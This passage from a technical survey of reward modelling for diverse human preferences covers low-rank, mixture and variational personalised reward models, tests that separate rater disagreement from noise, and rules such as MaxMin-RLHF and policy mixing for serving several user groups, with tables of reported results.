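The pooled figure fell well below both separate figures. We would expect it to lie between them if the two halves had differed only in how noisy they were, so this is good evidence that the method detected the conflict between the instructions. But a developer who had only the pooled data could not make this comparison, and there is no general threshold for a low $r^2$. In the table, 0.53 appears once for pooled data and once for a single instruction, because the two versions of the model measure spread differently. Ordinary rater errors also widen the distributions, so a low value can mean noise as easily as disagreement.

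The second test concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, the researchers checked whether each reward model scored a safe answer higher than a harmful one. On ordinary prompts, they checked how often each model gave the higher score to the answer that raters had found more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Picks more helpful answer |
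|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | Pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the low-quantile rows, an answer's score is the 1st percentile of its distribution, which is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$ for a normal distribution. In the earlier example, the disputed answer had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so it scores about −6, far below the −1.2 of its rival, which had a mean of 0. An answer that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other gets a wide distribution and therefore a poor score.

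All of the improvement comes from this cautious scoring. Both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did when scored without it. Cautious scoring brought the categorical model's rate down to roughly half the standard model's, with a two-point loss in helpfulness. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them. A developer who had kept the instruction with each comparison could have trained two separate models and combined them deliberately.

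Maximising a low quantile suits safety better than taste, because it penalises any answer that people disagree about. A chatbot that did this would avoid a joke that most users love and a few find tiresome, and would prefer something nobody minds.

### What a spread of scores leaves out

Suppose a chatbot drafts three versions of a complaint letter, two formal (A and B) and one chatty (C). Half of the users like formal letters and dislike chatty ones, and the other half have the opposite taste. Each letter scores high with half of the users and low with the rest, so all three have the same distribution of scores. A developer can't tell from these distributions that showing A and C would give everyone a letter they like, while showing A and B would please only half. The developer also can't tell from them that someone who has just picked A over C would almost certainly like B.

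What is missing is the covariance, a number that is positive when the people who value one answer highly also tend to value the other highly. Writing it as $\sigma(a,b)$, the chance that a random person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2 - 2\sigma(a,b)}}\right)$$

if the values follow a joint normal distribution. Distributional preference learning uses the same formula with every covariance set to zero. Poddar and colleagues make the practical objection that such a model can register uncertainty about a reward but can't predict the reward of a particular user. When they built a dataset from two opposed users, it was right 49.6% of the time, no better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

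### Correlated tastes in sushi and films

The formula with covariances is the correlated model that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved can be learned from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise comparisons. They also tested it on real ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films. In each test, they gave the model a person's ranking of four items and used it to predict which of two other items that person would prefer. They compared it with a plain logit, which has one reward per item for the whole population and does not use the person's ranking.

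The results support the theory about data more than they support the model. The correlated model trained on comparisons did worse than the plain logit in all 16 combinations of dataset and features. When trained on best-of-three choices, it matched the logit's median accuracy to two decimal places in 14 of the 16, did better in one (68% against 66%, for a set of sushi that every participant had ranked in full) and did worse in one. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement over the logit modest and attribute this to the strong effect of an item's average popularity in these datasets. To the extent that most people's choices between two films are predictable, they can be predicted from which film is generally liked more.

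The correlations themselves look sensible. People who like the first *Spider-Man* film tend to like the second, with a correlation of 0.56, and people who like *Memento* tend not to like *Pearl Harbor* (−0.41). They matter more when the task is to choose a set of items. The researchers asked each model for the sushi menu of a given size that would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \in \text{menu}} X_i\Big]$$

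where $X_i$ is how much a random diner values item $i$, so that each diner counts only their favourite item on the menu. For a menu of two, the logit chose two kinds of tuna. The correlated model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which is a divisive item that appeals to people who care less for tuna. With menus of two or three items, more people in the test data found their favourite sushi on the correlated model's menu. A model can therefore be no better at predicting choices and still be better at deciding what to offer.

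The method needs a fixed list of items and a covariance for each pair. This works for a menu but not for a chatbot, whose answers are new each time, so the method has no covariances for them.

### Rewards built from shared parts

One way round this is to attach the correlations to people instead of answers. Assume that a small number of basic reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_B$ underlie everyone's preferences, and that people differ only in the weights they put on them. Person $i$'s reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

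$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\, R_b(x, y)$$

If one basic reward measures formality, everyone who weights it heavily will like letters A and B. More generally, the covariance between the rewards people assign to any two answers $a$ and $b$ is $R(a)^\top S\, R(b)$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of people's weights and $R(a)$ is the list of answer $a$'s basic rewards. The network can compute this for answers that nobody has seen.

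This is a low-rank model, because the table of every person's reward for every answer can be rebuilt from two smaller tables, one of each person's weights and one of each answer's basic rewards. Recommender systems have long predicted film ratings this way. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. It learns the basic rewards and the weights together, by maximum likelihood, from comparisons labelled with the person who made them. For a new user, it keeps the basic rewards fixed and fits only the weights, so it needs few comparisons from that user.

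*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, from Google DeepMind, proposes the same structure. Its main test used artificial users who either like or dislike each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. The model didn't receive these properties and had to learn its own. After ten comparisons by a new user, it predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. The language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons as examples, although preferences such as a liking for adverbs are probably rare among real people.

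The same experiment tested a method that needs less computation, which trains one reward function on everyone's data and then refits its last layer to each new user. This did no better than not adapting. The paper concludes that features learned from pooled data don't capture the ways in which people differ. But Bose and colleagues got good results with the frozen features of an ordinary reward model, by using labelled users to learn which few combinations of those features mattered. The refitted last layer may instead have failed because it had too many weights to determine from ten answers.

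Other variants share a different part of the model. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives each person a separate adjustment to the network's parameters, $\Delta\Theta_i = B W_i$, where the matrix $B$ is shared and $W_i is personal. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of human types, each with its own weights on known features, and studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward from a few of that person's choices in its input, without refitting.

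### Mixtures as a special case

If every person puts all their weight on a single basic reward, the shared-parts model becomes a mixture of reward functions. With labelled data and one fixed mode per person, the probability of all of person $i$'s choices, where $a_t$ is the answer chosen over $b_t$ in the $t$-th comparison, is

$$P(\text{choices of } i) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{t} \sigma\big(R_m(a_t) - R_m(b_t)\big)$$

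The product is inside the sum because the same mode produces all of the person's choices. If the data are anonymous, each comparison gets its own sum.

In an experiment very close to this case, Bose and colleagues used ten existing reward models to build 2,000 artificial users, nearly all of whom followed just one of the ten. After 45 comparisons from each training user, or nine from each new one, the low-rank model predicted 93.8% of choices correctly. A single reward function predicted 86.4%, which is surprisingly good for a population with ten modes. Each comparison was between a user's highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to a prompt, and the ten reward models probably often agree about those. According to the DeepMind paper, such models tend to agree considerably because each was fitted to pooled human judgements.

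A method called PAL lies between a mixture and a low-rank model. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), it borrows from ideal-point models, which political scientists use to place voters and candidates on a map. Each user has an ideal point, and the user should like an answer more the closer it is. In one version, the squared distance is

$$d_i(x, y) = \big\lVert f(e(x,y)) - f(Q w_i) \big\rVert^2$$

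where $e(x,y)$ is the language model's summary of the prompt and answer, the columns of $Q$ are a few prototype users, $w_i$ says how much person $i$ resembles each prototype, and $f$ is a small network that draws the map. In the ten-mode experiment PAL scored 85.7%, slightly below the single reward function. Assuming the right kind of structure is clearly not enough by itself, since the model also has to learn it from the available data.

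### A user summary inferred from past choices

Weighted sums are easy to fit, but they limit how people can differ. Variational preference learning, the method that Poddar and colleagues also tried on simulated robots, lets the reward depend on the person in any way a network can represent:

$$P(a \succ b \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(a, z) - r(b, z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the short summary of the user's past comparisons, and the network that produces it, the encoder, outputs a distribution $q(z \mid \text{past choices})$ over its possible values. Training maximises

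$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(a \succ b \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

averaged over users and their choices. The first term rewards a summary that predicts the user's other choices. The second, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder for straying from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, which stops it from giving every training user a private code that would mean nothing for anyone new.

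Comparisons don't determine the scale of rewards, and Poddar and colleagues found that the fitted rewards were much larger for some values of $z$ than for others. This difference would distort the training of a system that has to serve all users. They therefore replaced each item's reward with its average predicted chance of being preferred to other items, which is in effect a Borda count for one person.

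In their tests on language, the method did much better than a single reward function. One dataset had two artificial users who agreed about the best and worst of four pets but not about the two in the middle. On the disputed pairs, a single reward function predicted 63% of choices and the new method predicted 100%. In another dataset, one user judged answers by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and accuracy with the language model Llama 2 rose from 47% to 76%. With four such users and the smaller GPT-2, it rose from 53.5% to 61.5%. The DeepMind researchers imitated the four-user test as closely as they could with their reward-feature model and got 61.6%, so the more flexible method had no advantage over a weighted sum in that test.

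Bose and colleagues found that a fixed encoder's summary of a new user hardly changed as the user supplied more comparisons, so accuracy barely improved. Accuracy kept improving when they instead refitted the weights of a low-rank model.

Nearly all of these methods need to know which comparisons came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that crowd data often lack this information and proposes a way to learn both the objectives and the distribution of preferences without it. Many populations could produce the same anonymous comparisons, so what such a method recovers must depend heavily on the structure it assumes.

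### Telling disagreement from noise

The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors could come from a 16% error rate or from a 16% minority with the opposite taste. Asking the same people the same question again would distinguish these explanations. A person's two answers would always match if people differed only in taste, but would match just 73% of the time, as often as answers from two different people, if all the disagreement came from errors.

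In general, let $p_h$ be the chance that person $h$ picks the first of two answers, and $p$ the average of $p_h$ over people. Two answers from the same person match with probability $\mathbb{E}[p_h^2 + (1-p_h)^2]$ and two from different people with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Subtracting gives

$$\text{match within a person} - \text{match between people} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_h)$$

The variance of $p_h$ is zero if everyone has the same chance of picking the first answer, even if their choices are noisy. Suppose people matched their own earlier answers 85% of the time and other people's answers 73% of the time. Disagreement would then account for (85 − 73)/(100 − 73), or about 44%, of the variation in answers, and noise would account for the rest.

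Repeating a question doesn't always separate noise from firm opinion. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes noise look like firm opinion. Someone whose preferences change with mood will seem noisy if the repeats are days apart and firm if they are minutes apart. Asking again at both intervals would help to show whether preferences change in this way.

Without repeats, a developer can look for patterns across different questions. Independent mistakes aren't correlated across questions, so if the raters who go against the majority on one question also tend to do so on others, something about those raters is responsible, though it might only be carelessness. A careless rater agrees with the majority about half the time at worst, but a rater with opposed tastes can agree much less often. Agreement well below 50%, over enough questions to rule out chance,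 points to a different reward function.

A further test is to add modes or personal weights and check whether the model gives a higher probability to answers it wasn't fitted to. The test should use some of each person's answers for fitting and hold out others, because anonymous held-out answers can hide the improvement. In the earlier example, one group wants fast robots, an equal group wants slow ones, and people compare the fastest run with the slowest. If the held-out answers are anonymous, a correct two-mode model gives each one a probability of ½, as a single reward function does. If the model first sees one answer by the same person, it gives the matching answer a probability of about 0.9, and the average uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.45 bits.

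The evaluation should also include people who weren't in the training data, since a model with personal parameters can memorise its raters. Shuffling the raters' names is a useful control. If personal weights still improve the predictions afterwards, the gain comes from the larger model rather than from differences between people.

The DeepMind paper shows how much knowing the person could improve predictions. Suppose people's choices on a question vary, with a random person picking the first option with probability $p$ and person $h$ picking it with probability $p_h$. The best guess is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$ if the person is unknown and $\mathbb{E}[\max(p_h, 1-p_h)]$ if the person is known. For the InstructGPT figures, the best guess for an unknown person is right 84% of the time, whether choices vary because of error or taste. Knowing the person leaves this at 84% if the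 cause is error but raises it to 100% if it is taste. A large gain from knowing the person is therefore good evidence of disagreement. No gain is weaker evidence against it, because the model may have failed to learn what people want.

The same paper has advice about whom to ask. It bounds the gap between a reward model's average loss on its training data and its average loss on new people and questions. With $m$ raters who each give $n$ answers, the bound depends on

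$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid H)]}{n} + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid H])\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on an answer and $H$ is the rater. The first term is the variation within one rater's answers, which shrinks as each rater gives more. The second is the variation between raters, and only more raters can reduce it. With a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a new draw of a rater. A developer who follows this to the letter can't run any of the tests above, though, since they all need several answers from the same person.

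### Constructed users and real ones

The largest gains come from simulated users designed to disagree. In their helpfulness and honesty test, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed. A single reward function must then get one user wrong on every remaining pair, so its score of about 50% follows from the design. The DeepMind researchers also filtered the data in one of their tests, which used existing reward models in place of users. They kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. Even with this filtering, their method did significantly better than the single reward function in some cases but only matched it in others.

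Filtering like this is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it exaggerates what a developer would gain on ordinary data. If a fifth of all comparisons are disputed, and a personal model is right on 75% of those while a single model is right on 50%, the overall difference is five percentage points.

Bose and colleagues used both kinds of user, so their results allow a direct comparison. The figures are the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly, averaged over people in the training data and new people.

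| Users | Single reward | Variational | PAL | Low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed, ten distinct types | 86.4 | 86.5 | 85.7 | 93.8 |
| Constructed, most similar | 93.2 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 96.0 |
| 40 raters of Reddit summaries | 63.7 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| 1,286 participants in PRISM | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.9 | 71.0 |

PRISM is a collection of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries, who gave feedback on the answers. For new participants, the single reward function was right 61.0% of the time, compared with 59.0% for PAL and 58.2% for variational preference learning. Both of those models had done better than the single reward function on participants seen in training, PAL by almost seven points. One would expect this pattern if the two models had memorised their raters.

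For the Reddit raters, PAL's advantage over the single reward function shrank with more data. With 100 comparisons from each training rater, PAL scored 64.5% and the single reward function 60.0%. With 150, the single reward function had almost caught up. Much of the earlier gap must therefore have come from too little data, and an experiment that stopped at 100 would have overstated the importance of disagreement.

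The low-rank model did best in every row, and its result on PRISM is the strongest evidence here that real people differ in ways a reward model can learn. The gain there was surprisingly large, ten points for new participants from about four comparisons each. For any one person, the low-rank reward and the single reward are both weighted sums of the same frozen features, so the low-rank model's advantage doesn't come from being able to represent more complicated tastes. Its accuracy rose as it received more of a person's answers, which suggests that the personal weights matter, though nobody seems to have run the shuffled-names control on it.

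Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, found much smaller effects. They assembled a benchmark of 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of 7 comparisons per person, and 723 PRISM participants, with a median of 22. On this benchmark, variational preference learning and PAL correctly predicted 54% to 61% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error for the Chatbot Arena users were five to six percentage points, too wide to rank the methods.

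Their own method uses no numerical weights. A language model proposes explanations for why the user preferred one answer, keeps those that correctly predict the user's choices, and uses them to write a short description of the user. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, providing only a selection of the user's past choices as examples raised accuracy from 57% to 62% on Chatbot Arena and from 54% to 58% on PRISM. Adding the written description brought no further gain on Chatbot Arena. Giving the judge a PRISM participant's demographic details instead of the examples left accuracy at 54%.

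These low scores are hard to interpret because Ryan and colleagues kept only comparisons on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. They did this to find questions of opinion, but judges also disagree when two answers are about equally good, and then a user's choice may be too close to random for any model to predict. Asking some of the same users the same questions again would show whether 60% is far below the best possible score or already near it.

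## Acting on more than one reward function

A robot that has learned two reward functions for putting away a banana can still put it in only one place. The mixture gives the robot each reward function and the share of users who hold it, but the designer has to supply a rule for choosing between them. Training a single reward function on pooled rankings already applies such a rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this rule implicit and notes that the alternatives mostly make it more explicit.

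Suppose the robot has found two modes, and that their rewards happen to measure how much each group really values each shelf:

| Shelf | 60% of users | 40% of users | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ask each user | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c |

The top shelf has the highest average reward, although 40% of users get nothing from it. Under a rule that protects the worst-off group, the robot picks the middle shelf. If the robot asks first, every user gets the reward of their favourite shelf, minus a penalty c for answering the question.

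### The weighted average

To average, the robot multiplies each mode's reward by its mixing coefficient and adds the results. Someone who didn't know which group they would belong to would choose this way if they wanted the highest expected value.

Averaging the learned rewards again gives a single reward function, but it can differ from the one that pooled training fits. In the Pell Grant example, the pooled fit penalized the paragraph about the grant. If a system had instead learned the two groups' rewards separately, with equal noise in both, the paragraph would raise the average reward.

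Choosing by the average can leave a minority with nothing, and the choice depends on shares that the robot has to estimate. In the shelf example, the top shelf has the highest average only if the first group's share is above 56%. The middle shelf has the highest average between 45% and 56%, and the bottom shelf does below 45%. With 40 rankings, an estimated share of 60% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, even if the robot knows which mode produced each ranking. The mixing coefficient is a share of responses, so people who answer more often count for more unless the developer corrects for it.

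### Why different modes share no unit

Averaging has a deeper problem, which more data can't solve. Suppose people in mode $m$ prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta_m\,(u_m(a) - u_m(b))\big)$$

where $u_m$ is how much they value an item and $\beta_m$ is how reliably they choose what they value more. Their answers determine only the product $\beta_m u_m$, up to a constant. Doubling everyone's stakes in a mode has the same effect on the data as making its judges twice as reliable.

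Suppose the first group answers with $\beta = 0.2$ and the second, more carefully, with $\beta = 0.4$. The fitted rewards for the top, middle and bottom shelves are then 2, 1.2 and 0 for the first group, and 0, 2 and 4 for the second. Their averages are 1.2, 1.52 and 1.6, so the robot now chooses the bottom shelf. The choice changes even though nobody's values have, because the second group's higher $\beta$ gives its members twice the weight of the first group's in the average.

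Averaging therefore needs an extra assumption about how the modes compare. Brodkey and colleagues assume the same $\beta$ for every user, as Gölz and colleagues did in their work on distortion. A developer could instead rescale each mode so that its highest-scoring option gets 1 and its lowest-scoring option gets 0. With the original values, this gives averages of 0.6, 0.56 and 0.4, and the top shelf still has the highest average.

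But rescaling makes the choice depend on which options are listed. For example, the list could also include leaving the banana on the floor, which the first group values at −10 and the second at 0. The first group's rescaled values for the three shelves would then become 1, 0.8 and 0.5, while the second group's would stay at 0, 0.5 and 1. The averages would be 0.6, 0.68 and 0.7, so the bottom shelf would win because of an option that no one would choose.

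Other kinds of data could supply a unit. The developer could ask how long people would wait to get their preferred shelf, which would put every answer in seconds. That still assumes a second matters equally to everyone.

### Protecting the worst-off group

The worst-off rule maximizes the lowest value that any group gets. This keeps any group from losing everything for the sake of the others, and because the rule doesn't use the mixing coefficients, errors in them don't affect the choice. Low-quantile scoring is a similar idea for a model that hasn't identified the groups. If the robot can vary its choice from one banana to the next, it can improve on always using the middle shelf. Using the bottom shelf once in 11 times and the middle shelf otherwise gives both groups about 5.45 on average.

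The rule can greatly lower the average reward when the worst-off group is small. If the second group made up 1% of users, the rule would still choose the middle shelf. Compared with the top shelf, each user in that group would gain 5, while each of the other 99% would lose 4.

One possible compromise is a floor, where the robot maximises the average only among choices that give every group at least some minimum. With a minimum of 4, it would use the top shelf for one banana in five and the middle shelf for the rest, for an average of 5.68. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* treats averaging, limits on harm and resistance to manipulation as optimisation problems over the same set of possible impacts.

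The worst-off rule needs a common zero as well as a common unit. Adding 10 to all of the second group's rewards doesn't change its answers or which shelf has the highest average. But the lowest values for the top, middle and bottom shelves become 10, 6 and 0, so the rule switches to the top shelf.

A mode of random clicks causes a different failure. Its fitted reward is zero for every shelf, so no shelf's lowest value can be above zero, and in the shelf example all the shelves tie.

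### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave the first worked-out version of the worst-off rule for language models. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. It concerns the gap between two policies, both scored by one group's own reward minus the penalty for leaving the starting model. One policy is the best possible for that group, and the other comes from training on the pooled reward. For a group $u$ with share $\eta(u)$, their bound is

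$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\kappa^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty, $D$ is the maximum length of a feature vector, and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features. $L$ is $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that a policy gives to any answer. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other prefer the same answer in a pair, the distance for that pair is 0.7. With more groups, $\epsilon$ measures how much further group $u$ is from some other group than the rest are. The factor $1-\eta(u)$ makes the bound four times as large for a 20% minority as for an 80% majority.

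The theorem assumes linear rewards, bounded features, unlimited data, and one group that is more distinctive than all the others. It also assumes that the pooled reward reproduces the average choice probabilities exactly, which a Bradley-Terry reward usually can't do when the data come from several modes.

The printed bound is also too strong. The proof requires the squared distance between the pooled and group reward weights, but it uses $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ unsquared and also omits a square on $L$. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so $c$ must be tiny and the guaranteed gap is close to zero. The bound is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

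Even a correct bound wouldn't be a reason to choose the worst-off rule over other rules. When groups want different answers, no single policy can be best for every group. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that learning several rewards doesn't settle how one model should serve everyone, and they take their rule from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory.

Their method first sorts the annotators with the form of expectation-maximisation that assigns whole people to groups, so it needs a record of who gave each answer. It then looks for the policy that solves

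$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R_u(y)\big] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. When another group's expected reward becomes the lowest, training switches to that group.

In a small experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated users, 80% of whom liked positive reviews and 20% of whom liked short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. A review can easily be both, so satisfying the minority would require little sacrifice from the majority.

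The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed user groups. For each pair, the training data came from 60 users simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each group, and the clustering assigned all 60 to the correct group after four rounds.

For one pair, the researchers also trained single reward models on unequal groups. With equal groups, the model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%. The researchers report a fall in total accuracy from 68.6% to 56.8%, but that total counts both groups equally. If each group is weighted by its share of the training users, accuracy stays at about 69%, because the larger group's gain offsets the smaller group's loss.

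The researchers then compared the trained models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, again using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often each trained model won, with the first group's figure listed first. In the last column, the first group was ten times as large as the second.

| What the two groups wanted | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
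| Easy for a child / only for specialists | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / very informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly and funny / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The minority gained 10 to 15 percentage points under MaxMin-RLHF compared with the single reward learned from unequal groups. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, the second group gained only 2 to 8 points, and differences of that size could easily be chance with 50 prompts.

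The first group's win rate under MaxMin-RLHF was only 0.3 to 1.1 points below its best result from any single reward. Such a small loss is surprising, since an answer that suits only specialists can hardly suit a child. Perhaps much of the improvement over the original model came from qualities that both groups liked.

### Small minorities and the cost of finding them

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, so the group that most needs protection may have the least data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, measured the effect on film reviews. The majority cared only that the reviews were short, while the minority also wanted them to be positive. As the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.673 to 0.590. A policy trained with the true rewards scored 0.808.

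Their remedy is to build every group's reward from shared parts, as the low-rank models do for individuals, so that the majority's data help to estimate the minority's reward. The minority then scored 0.725 with a 20% share and 0.687 with a 1% share. On school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted long, Socratic explanations, the shared version did better than separate reward models when the minority's share was 10% or less, but worse at 15% and 20%, so the shared structure mainly helps when a group has little data of its own.

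The worst-off rule needs extra data because the system has to learn which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons are sufficient. This number grows with $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the next, so halving $\Delta$ multiplies the number by 16.

They identify the worst-off group as the one whose own ideal policy spreads its probability most widely over the answers. If so, careless judges would make their group look worse off, because noise flattens the fitted reward and so spreads out the policy. But adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any group's ideal policy. The group with the most spread-out policy is therefore sure to be the worst off only if something else fixes the constants.

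### Mixing finished policies

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, deal with the constants directly and avoid most of the reinforcement learning. They train one policy $\pi_k$ for each objective and combine the finished policies:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \prod_{k} \pi_k(y)^{w_k}, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The developer can set the weights $w_k$ by hand for an average, or let an algorithm find the ones that solve the worst-off problem. Before comparing the rewards, the method normalises each of them:

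$$\tilde R_k(y) = R_k(y) - \kappa \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{start}}}\big[e^{R_k(y')/\kappa}\big] = \kappa \log\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

After this step, each group's ideal policy scores exactly zero once the penalty is included. Any other policy scores below zero by $\kappa$ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from that ideal. The method therefore looks for the policy that minimizes the largest shortfall from any group's ideal.

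Suppose the robot starts out equally likely to use each shelf, and $\kappa = 1$. The first group's ideal policy uses the top shelf 98% of the time, and the second group's uses the bottom shelf 99% of the time. If the robot tossed a coin to choose between these policies, it would almost never use the middle shelf. Multiplying the policies gives the top, middle and bottom shelves probabilities of about 25%, 45% and 30%. The middle shelf is the most likely because it is the only one that isn't extremely unlikely under either policy.

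Normalising sets each group's zero point but doesn't give the groups a common unit. More careful judges still produce larger reward gaps, so a departure from their ideal counts for more.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5-7B with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the objectives. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models. They report win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

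| Penalty | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Weak | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 |
| Weak | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| Strong | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Strong | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| Strong | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 |

MPO had the highest minimum score at both penalty settings, and this minimum is what the worst-off rule maximises. With the weak penalty, it scored only 1.5 points higher than Reward Soups in helpfulness, but 6.3 points lower in harmlessness and 2.3 lower in humour. Its answers were still less helpful than the starting model's. With the strong penalty, it scored almost nine points higher than MaxMin-RLHF in helpfulness and less than one point lower in harmlessness.

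These are trade-offs between objectives and don't show how much a majority of users would give up. The method also assumes that the developer knows which objective each comparison is for. Wang and colleagues claim a large reduction in computation but give no timings. The system must keep several policies in memory, and adding an objective means finding the weights again.

### Voting between answers

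Voting doesn't require a unit or a zero. In the shelf example, 60% of users prefer the top shelf to either alternative, so both majority rule and Nash learning, the game-theoretic method, choose it. If equal majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, Nash learning uses each answer a third of the time. Both rules need only the pooled win rates, so the system doesn't have to learn the modes.

As with the Pell Grant, the weakness is that votes barely reflect how much each group stands to gain or lose. If the first group valued the middle shelf at 9.9 instead of 6, it would lose almost nothing by switching to that shelf, and the other group would get 5, but the top shelf would still win an error-free vote.

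### A separate policy for each group

The choice becomes easier if different users can get different answers. Suppose there are two equally common types of user and two answers, and each type gets a reward of 1 from a different answer and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats both types the same gives an average reward of 0.5, while a policy that gives each type its preferred answer gives every user 1.

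Brodkey and colleagues study this for groups that a company can observe, such as age groups or coffee experts. Such groups overlap, and treating every combination of ten yes-or-no traits separately could require 1,024 policies. Their algorithm instead keeps one distribution over answers for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. Each comparison a user makes updates the distributions for all of their groups. Adding more groups only slightly increases the number of comparisons needed, but a group half as large needs about twice as many comparisons in total for the same accuracy.

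Choosing a policy based on people's observed traits helps only if those traits predict preferences. If 60% of every age group wanted the top shelf, separate policies for each age group would still put everyone's banana there. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when the traits carry no information about preferences, trait-based policies can't achieve a better worst-case guarantee than a shared policy.

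Modes learned from anonymous rankings aren't linked to user traits, so they may show that two policies are needed without showing which one a new user should get. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging (2026)* argues for preserving different preferences during reward learning, but leaves how to interpret the modes and use them in deployed systems to later research. Interpretation matters because a mode may represent careless clicking or an instruction to ignore safety, and neither should get its own policy. Separate policies also don't resolve conflicts over a shared result, such as when two people use the same kitchen.

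### Asking the user, or guessing

In the shelf example, asking gives each user a reward of 10 − c, which beats the best average without asking whenever c is below 4. The 60% who want the top shelf would have got it anyway, so they lose c, while the other 40% gain 10 − c.

The robot doesn't need to ask every user. Let $p$ be the probability that the current user belongs to the first group. The top shelf is worth $10p$ on average, the middle shelf $5 + p$, and the bottom shelf $10(1-p)$. If asking lowers the reward by 1, it is worthwhile when $p$ is between 10% and 90%. For a new user, $p$ is 60%, so the robot should ask.

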